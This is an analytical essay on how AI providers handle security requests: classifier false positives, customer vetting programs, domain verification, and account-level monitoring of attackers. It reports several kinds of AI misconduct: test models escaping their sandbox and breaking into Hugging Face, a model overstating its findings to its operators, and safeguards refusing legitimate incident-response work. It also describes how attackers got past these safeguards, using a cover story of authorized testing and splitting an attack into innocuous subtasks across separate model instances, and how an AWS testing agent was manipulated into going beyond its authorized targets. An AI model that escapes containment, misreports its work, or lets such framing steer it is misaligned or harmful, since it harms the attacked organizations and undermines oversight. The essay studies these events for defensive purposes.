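These instructions come from an experiment on publicly available Qwen3 models, and nothing in the paper suggests that Anthropic, where Roger works, uses them to protect Claude. Still, a reasonable person might write such a rule this way. Penetration testing for clients is legitimate work, so it seems natural to allow it, but the classifier can only check whether the text mentions such work, not whether the claim is true.

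Treating a claim of authorization as suspicious is not much better than trusting it. In the study by Campbell and colleagues, models refused 28.7% of honest students' prompts that contained attack-related words but no claim of authorization, and 50.0% of those that contained both. If attackers and testers make the claim about equally often, it deserves no weight in either direction, and most of the newer models in the CyberDualEval test came close to treating it that way.

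### What refusals cost Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had identified the source, describes the investigation. The company's security team had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

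The team first tried frontier models through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. Hugging Face said this happened because the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company did not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

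The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. The team ran it on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. The attacker's data, including the stolen credentials, also never left the team's systems.

The refusals seem to have broken the principle of judging requests by their content, so they are not good evidence against it. Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response as benign, so if the blocked model was Fable 5, the block was a false positive by the company's own definition. Linder's experts rated a similar request, to search a network log for signs of intrusion, as having significant defensive benefit. A timeline of an attack that has already happened gives the attacker almost no help. The guardrails probably reacted to the attack code in the input, when they should have judged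 the output.

Campbell and colleagues found something like this in the older models. They could predict refusals fairly well from a prompt's overall meaning, but only slightly better than chance from a list of suspicious words and authorization claims. They concluded that models refuse requests that resemble harmful ones. The models refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system against attack and 34.3% of requests to analyze malware, but no requests to analyze logs. Hugging Face's task was also log analysis, which makes it more likely that the exploit code in the log was the problem.

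The incident set off a policy argument. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that defenders responding to an incident can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or get their account flagged. Delangue's business depends on open models, so he has an interest in this conclusion. In its written account, his company takes a milder position, saying that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models and advising defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident.

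Sacks has a strong case about log analysis, where a refusal protected nobody because a free model did the work within hours. Anthropic already accepts a version of his argument by allowing Fable 5 to look for flaws that other models can find. The argument is much weaker for abilities that only the strongest models have, because an attacker who is refused has no equally good model to turn to.

### A testing tool that stopped working

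In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) describe building Inspectra, a penetration-testing platform that runs on commercial AI models. One component writes prompts to attack the AI features in a client's product. Midway through the project, that component began refusing work it had done the week before, although nobody had changed the code. The team traced the refusals to a change in the model provider's safety classifier, and discusses the episode alongside Anthropic's changes to Fable 5.

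Refusals like these can mislead a client as well as delay a test. If the component declines to write an attack and the platform records the attempt as a failure, the target looks safer than it is. Noumi and colleagues recommend running a fixed set of known requests at the start of every campaign, so that testers notice a change in the classifier before they mistake it for good security. They also advise being able to switch providers. They calculate that losing access for 18 days in a year, as Fable 5's users did, leaves a tool available about 95.1% of the time, and that a second, independent provider raises this to about 99.76%. They note that assuming independence is optimistic, because one government order could cover several providers.

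Noumi and colleagues explain the change in terms of thresholds. A classifier scores each request and blocks those above a threshold. If the provider lowers the threshold to catch more attacks, it also blocks honest work that scored just below the old one. Only a better scoring method can avoid this tradeoff. Anthropic retrained its classifier in June, but because it reported both more successful blocking and more false alarms, Noumi and colleagues suspect that it mostly traded one kind of error for the other.

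For penetration testing, a better threshold would not be enough to solve the problem. Unlike Hugging Face's log analysis, Inspectra's attack prompts were offensive material that would have been useful to a criminal, so a perfect judge of content would score them the same whoever had asked. Noumi and colleagues advise testers to declare their authorized scope in every system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) because, they argue, doing so has no downside. Campbell's results suggest that it may have one with older models, and a provider that judges only the request should ignore the declaration.

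### Whether the false positives are worth it

Anthropic wrote that it knew the false positives would frustrate users but accepted them to make the model's other abilities widely available. Fortune (2026) reported the company's early figure that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without a handover to Opus. That figure covers all users, most of whom never ask about security, so it is a poor measure of the burden on testers.

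Anthropic made the same trade-off for biology, on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic. The inequality supports this reasoning when H is very large, because the harm from even a rare attacker can then outweigh the benefit to thousands of honest users, and the provider should refuse them all. This plausibly applies to writing new exploits with one of the strongest models available. Linder and colleagues add that a small fraction of attacks causes most of the total damage, which makes the average harm a poor guide and favours caution about the most capable answers.

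The reasoning fails for requests like Hugging Face's. When H is close to zero, answering is better even if many of the senders are attackers. A provider might reply that its classifier cannot always tell an incident log from an attacker's own code, so blocking some log analysis is part of the same tradeoff. That is fair for a classifier that examines only the user's input, but Anthropic's classifiers can also act on the model's output, and a timeline of an intrusion looks quite different from an improved exploit. Putting more weight on the output should reduce these false positives without helping attackers much.

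Blocking a request protects people only to the extent that the attacker can't get equivalent help elsewhere. Someone who uses an open-weight model with no safeguards, or a successful jailbreak, avoids the restrictions that still burden defenders. Campbell and colleagues make this complaint on behalf of defenders, and Hugging Face was likewise bound by rules that did not bind the intruder. The value of a block therefore has to be judged again each time a new open model comes out.

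Better classifiers would do little to help honest penetration testers. If a provider judges only the request, it is right by that standard to refuse them an exploit. It can serve them only if it learns something about them that the request does not contain.

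## The view that customers should be verified before they are trusted

Before the work begins, a provider can ask customers for evidence of who they are, such as a passport, company registration or professional accreditation. An attacker can't produce these by typing a claim into a prompt. The provider could then relax its blocks for verified customers and would no longer need the usage log to establish their identity.

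OpenAI made this case when it launched its first vetting program. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code. The user may want to repair the code or attack a system that runs it, and restrictions that treat both alike have slowed down people working in good faith. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) adds that risk depends on the user and the evidence that the user is trustworthy, as well as on the model.

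Vetting lowers p, the share of attackers among the people sending a request. If one sender in a thousand is an attacker, and an honest applicant is 20 times as likely as an attacker to pass vetting, then about one approved customer in 20,000 is an attacker. Without vetting, answering does more good than harm as long as the harm of answering one attacker is less than 999 times the benefit of answering one honest user. Vetting raises that limit to nearly 20,000 times.

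This gain could shrink if attackers apply more eagerly than honest users, which they may do because an approved account is so useful to them. It could also shrink because approved customers get stronger help, so each attacker who is approved can do more harm. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their checks in some detail but give no figure for how often attackers pass them.

### OpenAI: from Trusted Access to Daybreak

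OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on February 5, 2026, alongside its model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI. Teams that needed more access could ask to join an invitation-only program. In April, OpenAI announced it was expanding Trusted Access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It offered the most thoroughly vetted of them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model trained to refuse less.

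By May the program had three levels, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with a published flaw in widely used web software. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines to write code that exploits the flaw. The same model writes the code for a vetted user, but declines to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, builds a tool to attack the live site and checks it on a local practice copy. The published exchange contains no question about who owns the site.

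In August OpenAI reorganized these levels under Daybreak, its line of security products. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response, while Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained for offensive testing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the models completed highly sensitive requests, such as those for exploit chains and login bypasses. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. This is OpenAI's own test, and it covers only advanced requests, so it does not measure what Blue adds for everyday defensive work. But it does show that the model available through Red refuses very few of these advanced requests, which makes a mistake in vetting customers for Red more harmful.

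OpenAI's current rules are stricter for newer models. Blue access reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, which needs Red. Only organizations can apply for Red. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI launched on November 5, requires another approval on top of Red. An approved customer's own software can call it only from network addresses on an agreed list.

Reviewers may ask applicants about their organization, its security skills, the work they plan and the account they will use. OpenAI also relies on account security, monitoring and legal attestations, which are formal statements that customers can be held to. Since September 1 it has required individuals in Daybreak to log in with hardware security keys, small physical devices that are hard to phish. OpenAI writes in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that the measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse"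 and that they work together with its other safeguards.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's program started in spring 2026 with a single level of access to some of its Opus and Sonnet models. AppSec Santa (2026), a software-security newsletter, lists a report of the first approvals from May 11. One customer published the approval e-mail it received on September 2, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). In it, Anthropic says it has adjusted the safeguards on the customer's account to suit the uses the customer described, and will no longer block basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug-bounty work there by default.

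On October 6, 2026 Anthropic replaced the single level with three tiers and added Claude Mythos, its most capable line of models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorized penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Authorized testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
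| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Every applicant proves their identity. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and an organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Defense Access, applicants then describe their security work and accept the program's terms.

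Red Team Access requires evidence that the applicant already does this kind of work, and what counts depends on the applicant. An established testing firm needs one item in its own name, which can be an accreditation from a body such as CREST, full membership of an international forum of incident-response teams, or a recent credit in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software flaws. A smaller firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with offensive-security certificates, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months. An in-house team needs to show that its employer has a security program, name its lead, and offer proof of skill such as certificates or published research. Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check in a public registry, and says that a LinkedIn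 profile usually isn't enough.

The account rules are meant to limit access to the people Anthropic vetted. Defense Access customers must use multi-factor login (a password plus a second proof, such as a code) and replace API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, their login must also resist phishing, and they can no longer use long-lived API keys. Anthropic recommends that their software instead authenticate through the company's own login system, which issues short-lived credentials.

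Red Team customers already need phishing-resistant login and must attest to background checks on staff, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic takes the customer's word for much of this, but its developer console enforces some of the rules. The console blocks access until the settings comply, and an organization that exceeds its user limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

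Approval covers only work on the customer's own systems, including independent bug-bounty research. A testing firm therefore needs a second approval for testing clients' systems. It usually registers a "managed service", in which its staff use Claude and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. The firm explains how the service runs and names a company officer who signs off on it. A product that lets clients prompt the model directly cannot get approval yet. Anthropic's reason for the distinction, given in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), is that a malicious user with direct access can steer the model, whereas someone who receives only a patch or an alert cannot.

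OpenAI has a different rule. It bars customers from passing Daybreak on to their own clients, but lets them test systems they do not own if they have explicit permission. A testing firm's staff can apparently work on a client's network under the same approval.

### Google's Fairwind Program

Google selects partners more narrowly. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) lists governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used technology as Google's priorities, and reports more than 650 partners at the September 2 launch. Organizations apply through their Google Cloud account team. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the company runs background checks on each organization's security history and ethical record. Partners may give access only to their internal security, incident-response or penetration-testing teams, must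 track how employees use it, and cannot resell it.

Partners also get new models earlier. On October 1 Google released Gemini 4 Argon first to vetted defenders, in a version that *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) describes as free of guardrails. In November it opened another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to paying developers and businesses, according to *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (Kovacs, 2026). Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools* reports that Google is offering a cybersecurity version of Carbon to Japanese agencies, banks and infrastructure operators before general release.

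### Identity, occupation and permission

Verifying a customer can mean confirming who they are, whether they do security testing for a living, or whether a target's owner has agreed to a specific test. In May OpenAI wrote that wider access would need more confidence about who is using the model, what they are targeting and whether the work is authorized. The programs are much better at establishing identity and occupation than permission.

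| What the provider wants to know | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is | Photo ID or company registration | Identity verification | Background check on the organization |
| Whether the customer does this work | Accreditations, certificates, past reports | Description of security skills and planned work | Security history and ethical record |
| Whether this test of this target is authorized | Applicant's confirmation or agreement to the terms | Customer's agreement to the rules | Partner's agreement to the terms |

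Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it does not ask them to send the approvals. It does not list this confirmation among the evidence for commercial testing firms, although those firms accept the program's terms and may do only authorized testing. A small firm may submit a redacted contract, which shows that a client once hired it, but not that the owner of the next target has agreed to a test. Anthropic's approval for client work covers the firm's service as a whole, so Anthropic need not learn who each client is.

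A confirmation like this is still stronger evidence than the same words in a prompt. It comes from an identified person or company with an account, a reputation and perhaps an accreditation to lose, and a false one could later be used against them. This should deter an established firm from using the model to attack a company that never hired the firm. It will do far less to deter someone using another person's identity, or an employee who thinks nobody will check.

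Verification also fails when the applicant is honest but mistaken. Coalfire could have confirmed in good faith that its client had authorized the Iowa courthouse test. Anthropic could have checked every document Coalfire had and still not known that the sheriff would disagree.

Vetting a customer also gives little indication of what an AI agent will do once it is running. SANS, a security training organization, cites the OpenAI models that broke out of a test and into Hugging Face. OpenAI's own staff ran that test and had deliberately turned down the safeguards, so stricter vetting would not have prevented the break-in.

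### Proving control of the target

Some penetration testing products do check something about the target. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells AWS Security Agent, an AI agent that tests websites and other applications. AWS's *Enable penetration test* explains that the customer has to verify every target domain before a test. For a public site, the customer can either add a record to the domain's entry in DNS, the internet's directory of site names, or place a code that AWS supplies on the site's web server. Verifying a domain also covers its subdomains, so a customer who verifies example.com can test billing.example.com too. The customer can list outside services, such as a payment processor, that the agent may use during the test but must not attack.

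Requiring customers to prove that they control a company's DNS records blocks the simplest lie, because an attacker who falsely claims that the company hired them cannot edit those records. Such a check would probably have stopped the person in the Talos study who described live camera platforms as a capture-the-flag contest.

Some vendors treat domain verification as proof of permission. Snyk's *Verify domain ownership* tells customers that verification proves they own the domain and have authorization to test it, and Pensar's *Verifying Domains* describes it as evidence of authorization. The check proves only that someone who could change the domain's records or web server took part at the time. A junior administrator could do that without their employer's consent, and so could an intruder who had taken over the server. A subdomain may also run on machines owned by another company that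 has not agreed to the test. The check sets no dates or rules about methods, so it establishes much less of an authorization than a signed scope document does.

AWS's check is even weaker for private networks. It confirms only that the domain name resolves to an address in the range reserved for private use, which keeps the test off the public internet but does not identify the owner.

The check can also fail. *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, reports that in July 2026 Richard Fan got AWS's agent to accept websites he did not control. IANS recommends confirming ownership again before every target and action, and stopping the agent if a redirect or a change in the domain's records leads it elsewhere. Its advisers also want the limits enforced outside the model, so that nobody can get around them by persuading the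 model.

AWS can do this because it operates the agent and knows which systems it targets. A company that sells access to a general model has a harder time, because the customer's own software often carries out the commands, on networks the provider cannot see. The provider could still require more than a promise before the model attacks a live site, such as a record on the client's domain that names the testing firm and the dates of the test. This would involve the client directly, which none of the three vetting programs does. It would not work for tests of internal networks, and a public record could tip off the defenders whom a red team is trying to surprise, but it seems a modest burden for ordinary tests of public websites.

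### Small firms, independent testers and delays

Vetting by credentials favours established firms over independent testers and new companies. On Anthropic's program, independent researchers and bug-bounty hunters can get only Defense Access, which lets them check whether a flaw is real but does not include penetration testing or exploit development. A solo consultant who registers a company can apply for Red Team Access, but cannot supply two certified testers and will need one of the other proofs, such as a CVE credit. A firm less than a year old is in the same position. OpenAI also restricts independent testers, since it does not take applications for Daybreak Red from individuals.

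A firm with real clients can meet Anthropic's requirements fairly easily, and the option of a CVE credit helps skilled newcomers. But a CVE credit shows that someone can find flaws, and so can a talented criminal, such as the extortionist who also claimed to collect bug bounties. Stricter requirements meant to keep out such people would also exclude more honest beginners, and the programs publish nothing that would show whether the current requirements are too strict or too lax.

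Delay matters because penetration tests are often arranged at short notice. Most have to fit into a week, while Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications in two weeks and says high demand is causing longer waits. Approval for client work takes about another week. A firm that applied only after winning a contract would probably finish the job before it heard back. Approval covers an organization, not a single project, so an established firm waits only once. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier get it while Anthropic reviews the rest of their request, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

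Approved customers can still face refusals, and Anthropic warns that its classifiers will block some permitted work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* counts vetting programs among the obstacles. SANS writes that "almost everyone" in cyber defense is outside the trusted-access programs, and advises these defenders to run a capable model on their own infrastructure.

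### Who decides who counts as a defender

Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" in June, after organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to its restricted Mythos model. Access matters commercially as well as technically, because a testing firm that has it can find flaws that a rival without it would miss. The providers also sell security products, such as Anthropic's Claude Security code scanner and a Daybreak tool for security assessments, so they may be deciding on access for their own competitors. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, argues that opaque access decisions can work as market gatekeeping, and that leaving them entirely to individual companies risks public harm.

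OpenAI replies that it does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants clear, objective criteria and automated checks, so that access rests on evidence rather than someone's opinion of the applicant. This is a fair answer for individuals proving their identity, but it is less convincing for the higher tiers, where OpenAI also weighs an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That is a matter of judgement and probably favours well-known firms. Anthropic publishes a list of acceptable evidence, so applicants can more easily predict its decisions, but it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

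Some critics want different gatekeepers rather than none. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists trusted-access programs among the things that make frontier models useful to defenders. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* proposes that developers promote access, manage it or deny it by default, depending on what a model can do and who needs it. This refinement is sensible because an ability that open models already offer hardly justifies a background check, while one that only the strongest model has may justify several.

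Government involvement could make access decisions more legitimate but also less predictable. Panelists quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* broadly agreed that leaving access to the companies' private deliberations was inadequate for a matter of national security. The executive order they were discussing requires a 30-day government review before developers share new models with trusted partners, which adds another delay for defenders.

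In June the US government intervened abruptly. Its export controls on Fable 5 began as a letter from the Commerce Secretary ordering Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the administration to reverse the decision. The order also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic was offering only to organizations it had selected, so passing Anthropic's vetting did not protect an organization's foreign staff from losing access.

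Anthropic now reviews every application for Specialized Access in depth with the US government. Applicants must show that they are authorized to test the kind of systems they name, and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. US officials may know better than any AI company who has the right to authorize a test of an American power grid, so their involvement could supply some of the evidence that the other tiers lack. Grid operators in other countries would have to accept that the US government helps decide whether they may use the model to test their own equipment.

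## The view that conduct over time gives attackers away

Account-level monitoring means judging an account by its conduct over many sessions. Vetting establishes who a customer is, and a classifier can estimate how much harm one answer could do, but neither shows a provider much about what the customer is currently doing. The account's whole record may remove some of the ambiguity of single requests. A penetration test has a client, a list of systems, an end date and someone waiting for the report, all of which an attack lacks, so the two ought to look different after enough sessions.

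Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal operation, labelled GTG-2002, that fits this argument well. The criminal used Claude Code to break into organizations, steal their data and threaten to publish it. An instruction file, which Claude received in every session, contained a cover story about testing network security under official support contracts. A reviewer who saw only the cover story would have had little reason to doubt it.

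The list of targets made the claim of authorized testing much harder to believe. The operation may have affected 17 or more organizations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal had looked for victims by scanning thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones. In a simulated session summary that Anthropic published to illustrate the case, Claude first connects to several remote-access points and then identifies the organizations behind them. A hired tester knows who the client is before scanning.

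The use of the data was even clearer evidence of an attack. Claude analysed the victims' finances to work out suitable ransoms, and the criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Claude also wrote ransom notes with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, and drew up "profit plans" that compared extorting the organization, selling its data and blackmailing individuals named in it.

Most of these facts could have an innocent explanation on their own. Testing firms have many clients, bug-bounty hunters scan widely, and a red team may copy some records to prove it had access. Supporters of account-level monitoring can reply that an innocent explanation is unlikely when the facts appear together. That is reasonable, but the strength of the combined evidence depends on how often honest accounts show the same clues.

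### The espionage campaign known as GTG-1002

The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002, is a harder case because the attackers arranged the work so that individual requests would look harmless. They targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

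Besides posing as security testers, the operators built a software framework that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. One instance might scan a network while another checked whether a password worked. The framework tracked progress and combined the results, so each instance could do its task without being told what the whole job was for.

Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The operators stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign, according to Anthropic. The work divided roughly like this:

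| Stage | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Named the targets and set up the framework |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped services at several organizations at once | Very little |
| Breaking in | In one example, found a flaw, then wrote and tested an exploit (1–4 hours) | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack (2–10 minutes) |
| Spreading | Collected credentials and tried them on internal systems | Reviewed them and approved access to sensitive systems |
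| Taking data | In one example, searched a database, created a backdoor account, then downloaded and sorted the records (2–6 hours) | Approved what to take (5–20 minutes) |
| Handing over | Documented the credentials, systems and methods | Apparently passed the access to other teams |

Claude often overstated its results. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its claims.

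Anthropic's report briefly attributes its detection of the campaign to the "sustained nature of the attack", which supports the idea that conduct over time gives attackers away. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified at a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing in December 2025 that the company detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity (*The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Anthropic runs several automated systems, including classifiers and YARA rules, which search data for patterns typical of known malware. One of these systems prompted people to investigate immediately.

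Graham did not say which system it was. If it was a YARA rule, a recognizable piece of content gave the attackers away, and the case is weaker evidence for account-level monitoring than it first appears. Graham also described a network of many accounts, each working on parts of the attacks against different targets. The parts often looked benign separately and formed a malicious pattern only when combined, so a reviewer who studied one account for its full two weeks might still have missed it.

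During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations where it judged this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Investigators concluded from the volume and pace of activity that the AI was acting largely by itself. At its peak it made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first published the rate as thousands per second and corrected it the next day. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing stolen material and not explaining things to a person. A provider could measure these patterns without reading the content. But a commercial testing agent also works at machine speed, and Hugging Face's analysis of its incident log would have shown a similar imbalance between input and output.

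Other evidence helped to identify the group. Its concealed network infrastructure and choice of targets pointed to the Chinese state, and the operators kept Chinese working hours, with breaks for lunch and national holidays. None of this directly shows whether the group had permission, since a Chinese testing firm would keep similar hours. The notifications to victims may have been better evidence, because an organization that had ordered a test could have said so. Anthropic does not describe any replies.

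Judging by this case, account-level monitoring can work, but slowly. The attackers had up to two weeks before the investigation started, and by the end they had got into several organizations and apparently passed some of that access to others.

### How Anthropic scored 832 banned accounts

Two campaigns are too few to show which kinds of conduct matter. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) covers 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse over the previous year. It includes only those with enough detail to analyse.

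The team described each account's activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that groups methods by tactic, meaning the attacker's aim at each stage. Lateral movement, for instance, is the tactic of getting from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Each tactic includes techniques, the specific ways of achieving it, such as logging in to a second machine with a stolen password. The version in the study has 14 tactics. The catalogue covers what someone did to a system, but not whether the owner agreed to it.

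Anthropic summarized each account, and the team matched the actions in each summary to ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics. The team then scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding three parts.

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the user's intent is, technical skill, links to known threats, attempts to avoid detection |
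| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how risky the interface is |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences, as rated by classifiers and investigators |

Claude grades the user's skill from their prompts and tool use. The vulnerability score is highest for interfaces that let software or an agent act automatically, such as the API and Claude Code.

To illustrate the scoring, suppose a user works in Claude Code for three weeks and says the job is a test for a client. Claude scans the remote-access systems of 11 unrelated companies, gets into one of them with a stolen password, moves to two more of that company's servers and copies a folder of staff records. The user then tells Claude to clear the activity logs. Guru and colleagues give the maximum score for each part but not the points for each item within it, so the numbers here are guesses at what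 a scorer might decide.

The unrelated targets and cleared logs make the intent fairly clear, but the user's skill is ordinary and nothing connects the account to a known group, so threat might score 22 of 35. Claude did most of the work through one of the riskiest interfaces, so vulnerability might score 28 of 35. One company lost its staff records, but nobody seems to have sold or published them, so impact might score 16 of 30. The total would be 66, well above the study's average of 46.8.

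Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any part makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that the score would still register cases where only some parts are present. In their example, a beginner experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. Multiplication would give a score of zero because the beginner has no bad intent, but a provider would still want to know. The sum therefore measures how much attention an account deserves. Guru and colleagues point out that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed, and it is also not a probability that the user lacks permission.

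### What the scores showed

The typical account used Claude for 16 techniques, most of them preparatory. About 67% of the accounts used it to develop malware and about 65% to disguise code or files. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, and their average score was 56.4. Guru and colleagues found no other technique that predicted a high score nearly as well. The highest-risk accounts were also three to five times as likely as other accounts to use certain techniques for working inside a victim's network, such as credential dumping (copying stored passwords from a compromised computer).

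Part of the 56.4 probably follows from how the score works, because impact includes real consequences and an account already moving around a victim's network has usually caused some. The figure shows which behaviour goes with a high score on Anthropic's own scale, which nobody has checked against an outside measure such as victims' losses.

A user's skill and the number of techniques they used were much less informative. Skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, so each accounts for only about 7% or 8% of the variation. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. The model supplies much of the expertise, so using many advanced techniques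 no longer implies that an attacker is skilled.

GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had a similar profile, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30, so a provider that counted techniques would not have singled out the most dangerous operation in the data. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference in scores to the framework, which let Claude carry an attack from one stage to the next with little human help.

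### The missing comparison group

All 832 accounts belonged to people whom Anthropic had already judged to be attackers. The study's findings can be used to rank these people by how worrying they are, but the study included no legitimate testers, so it cannot show whether the same signs would distinguish attackers from honest users. Guru and colleagues did not set out to show this, but a provider needs to know it to tell the two groups apart, and readers could easily think the study had shown it.

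Lateral movement is hard to interpret because testers do it too, and they copy stored passwords for the same reason attackers do. In the study, 6.5% of banned accounts used Claude for lateral movement. If 3% of honest testers' accounts also did, seeing it would roughly double the odds that an account belongs to an attacker. If 13% did, seeing it would halve those odds, and the best marker of a dangerous attacker would instead be evidence of an honest tester. The higher figure is quite possible, since testing internal networks is a normal service and most of the banned accounts never got that far with Claude's help.

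The risk score has a similar problem. Suppose the user in the invented example had a contract with the one company, left the other ten alone and did not clear any logs. The threat score might fall from 22 to 9, and the impact score from 16 to 8, because the records went no further and only the potential harm remained. The vulnerability score would stay at 28, since the model and the interface are the same. The total would be 45, less than two points below the average banned account. The example scores are invented, but in the real scoring system up to 35 points do not depend on who the user is or what they intend.

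The sample also leaves out attackers whom Anthropic didn't catch, who may behave differently, perhaps by using the model only for preparation or by never saying anything revealing. Any honest tester whom Anthropic banned by mistake and included in the sample was counted as an attacker. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but the team acknowledges that better detection may explain some of the increase.

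The signs also become less useful as attackers change their habits. Between the two halves of the year, the use of Claude to find accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. As less skilled users start working inside networks, lateral movement will no longer distinguish the most dangerous ones, and Anthropic acknowledges that this is already happening. It considers the software that attackers build around the model, such as GTG-1002's framework, a more durable sign.

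Conduct over time may help rank attackers, but it looks much less promising for recognizing testers, because honest firms build the same kind of software as attackers. Inspectra and AWS Security Agent both automate penetration tests, as do the 13 open-source systems that Peng and colleagues examined. Anthropic has expanded its classifiers to catch techniques associated with high scores and is developing ways to detect automated multi-step attacks. Without a comparison group, it cannot tell how many of the accounts these tools flag will belong to testing companies.

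### Signs that a comparison should test

More promising signs would come from what a client changes about the work. The recovered logs and Anthropic's two campaigns suggest at least four.

| Candidate sign | Where it appeared | Honest work that could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Many unrelated targets | About 30 organizations in GTG-1002, at least 17 in GTG-2002, at least 14 in the OALABS case | A testing firm with many clients, or a bug-bounty hunter |
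| No report to an owner | GTG-1002's documentation helped the attackers plan their next steps | A tester who writes the report without the model |
| Sale or ransom of data | GTG-2002 and the OALABS case | Very little, apart from a staged extortion exercise |
| Continued use of access after the test | GTG-1002 apparently handed its access to other teams | A second visit to check that the client's repairs worked |

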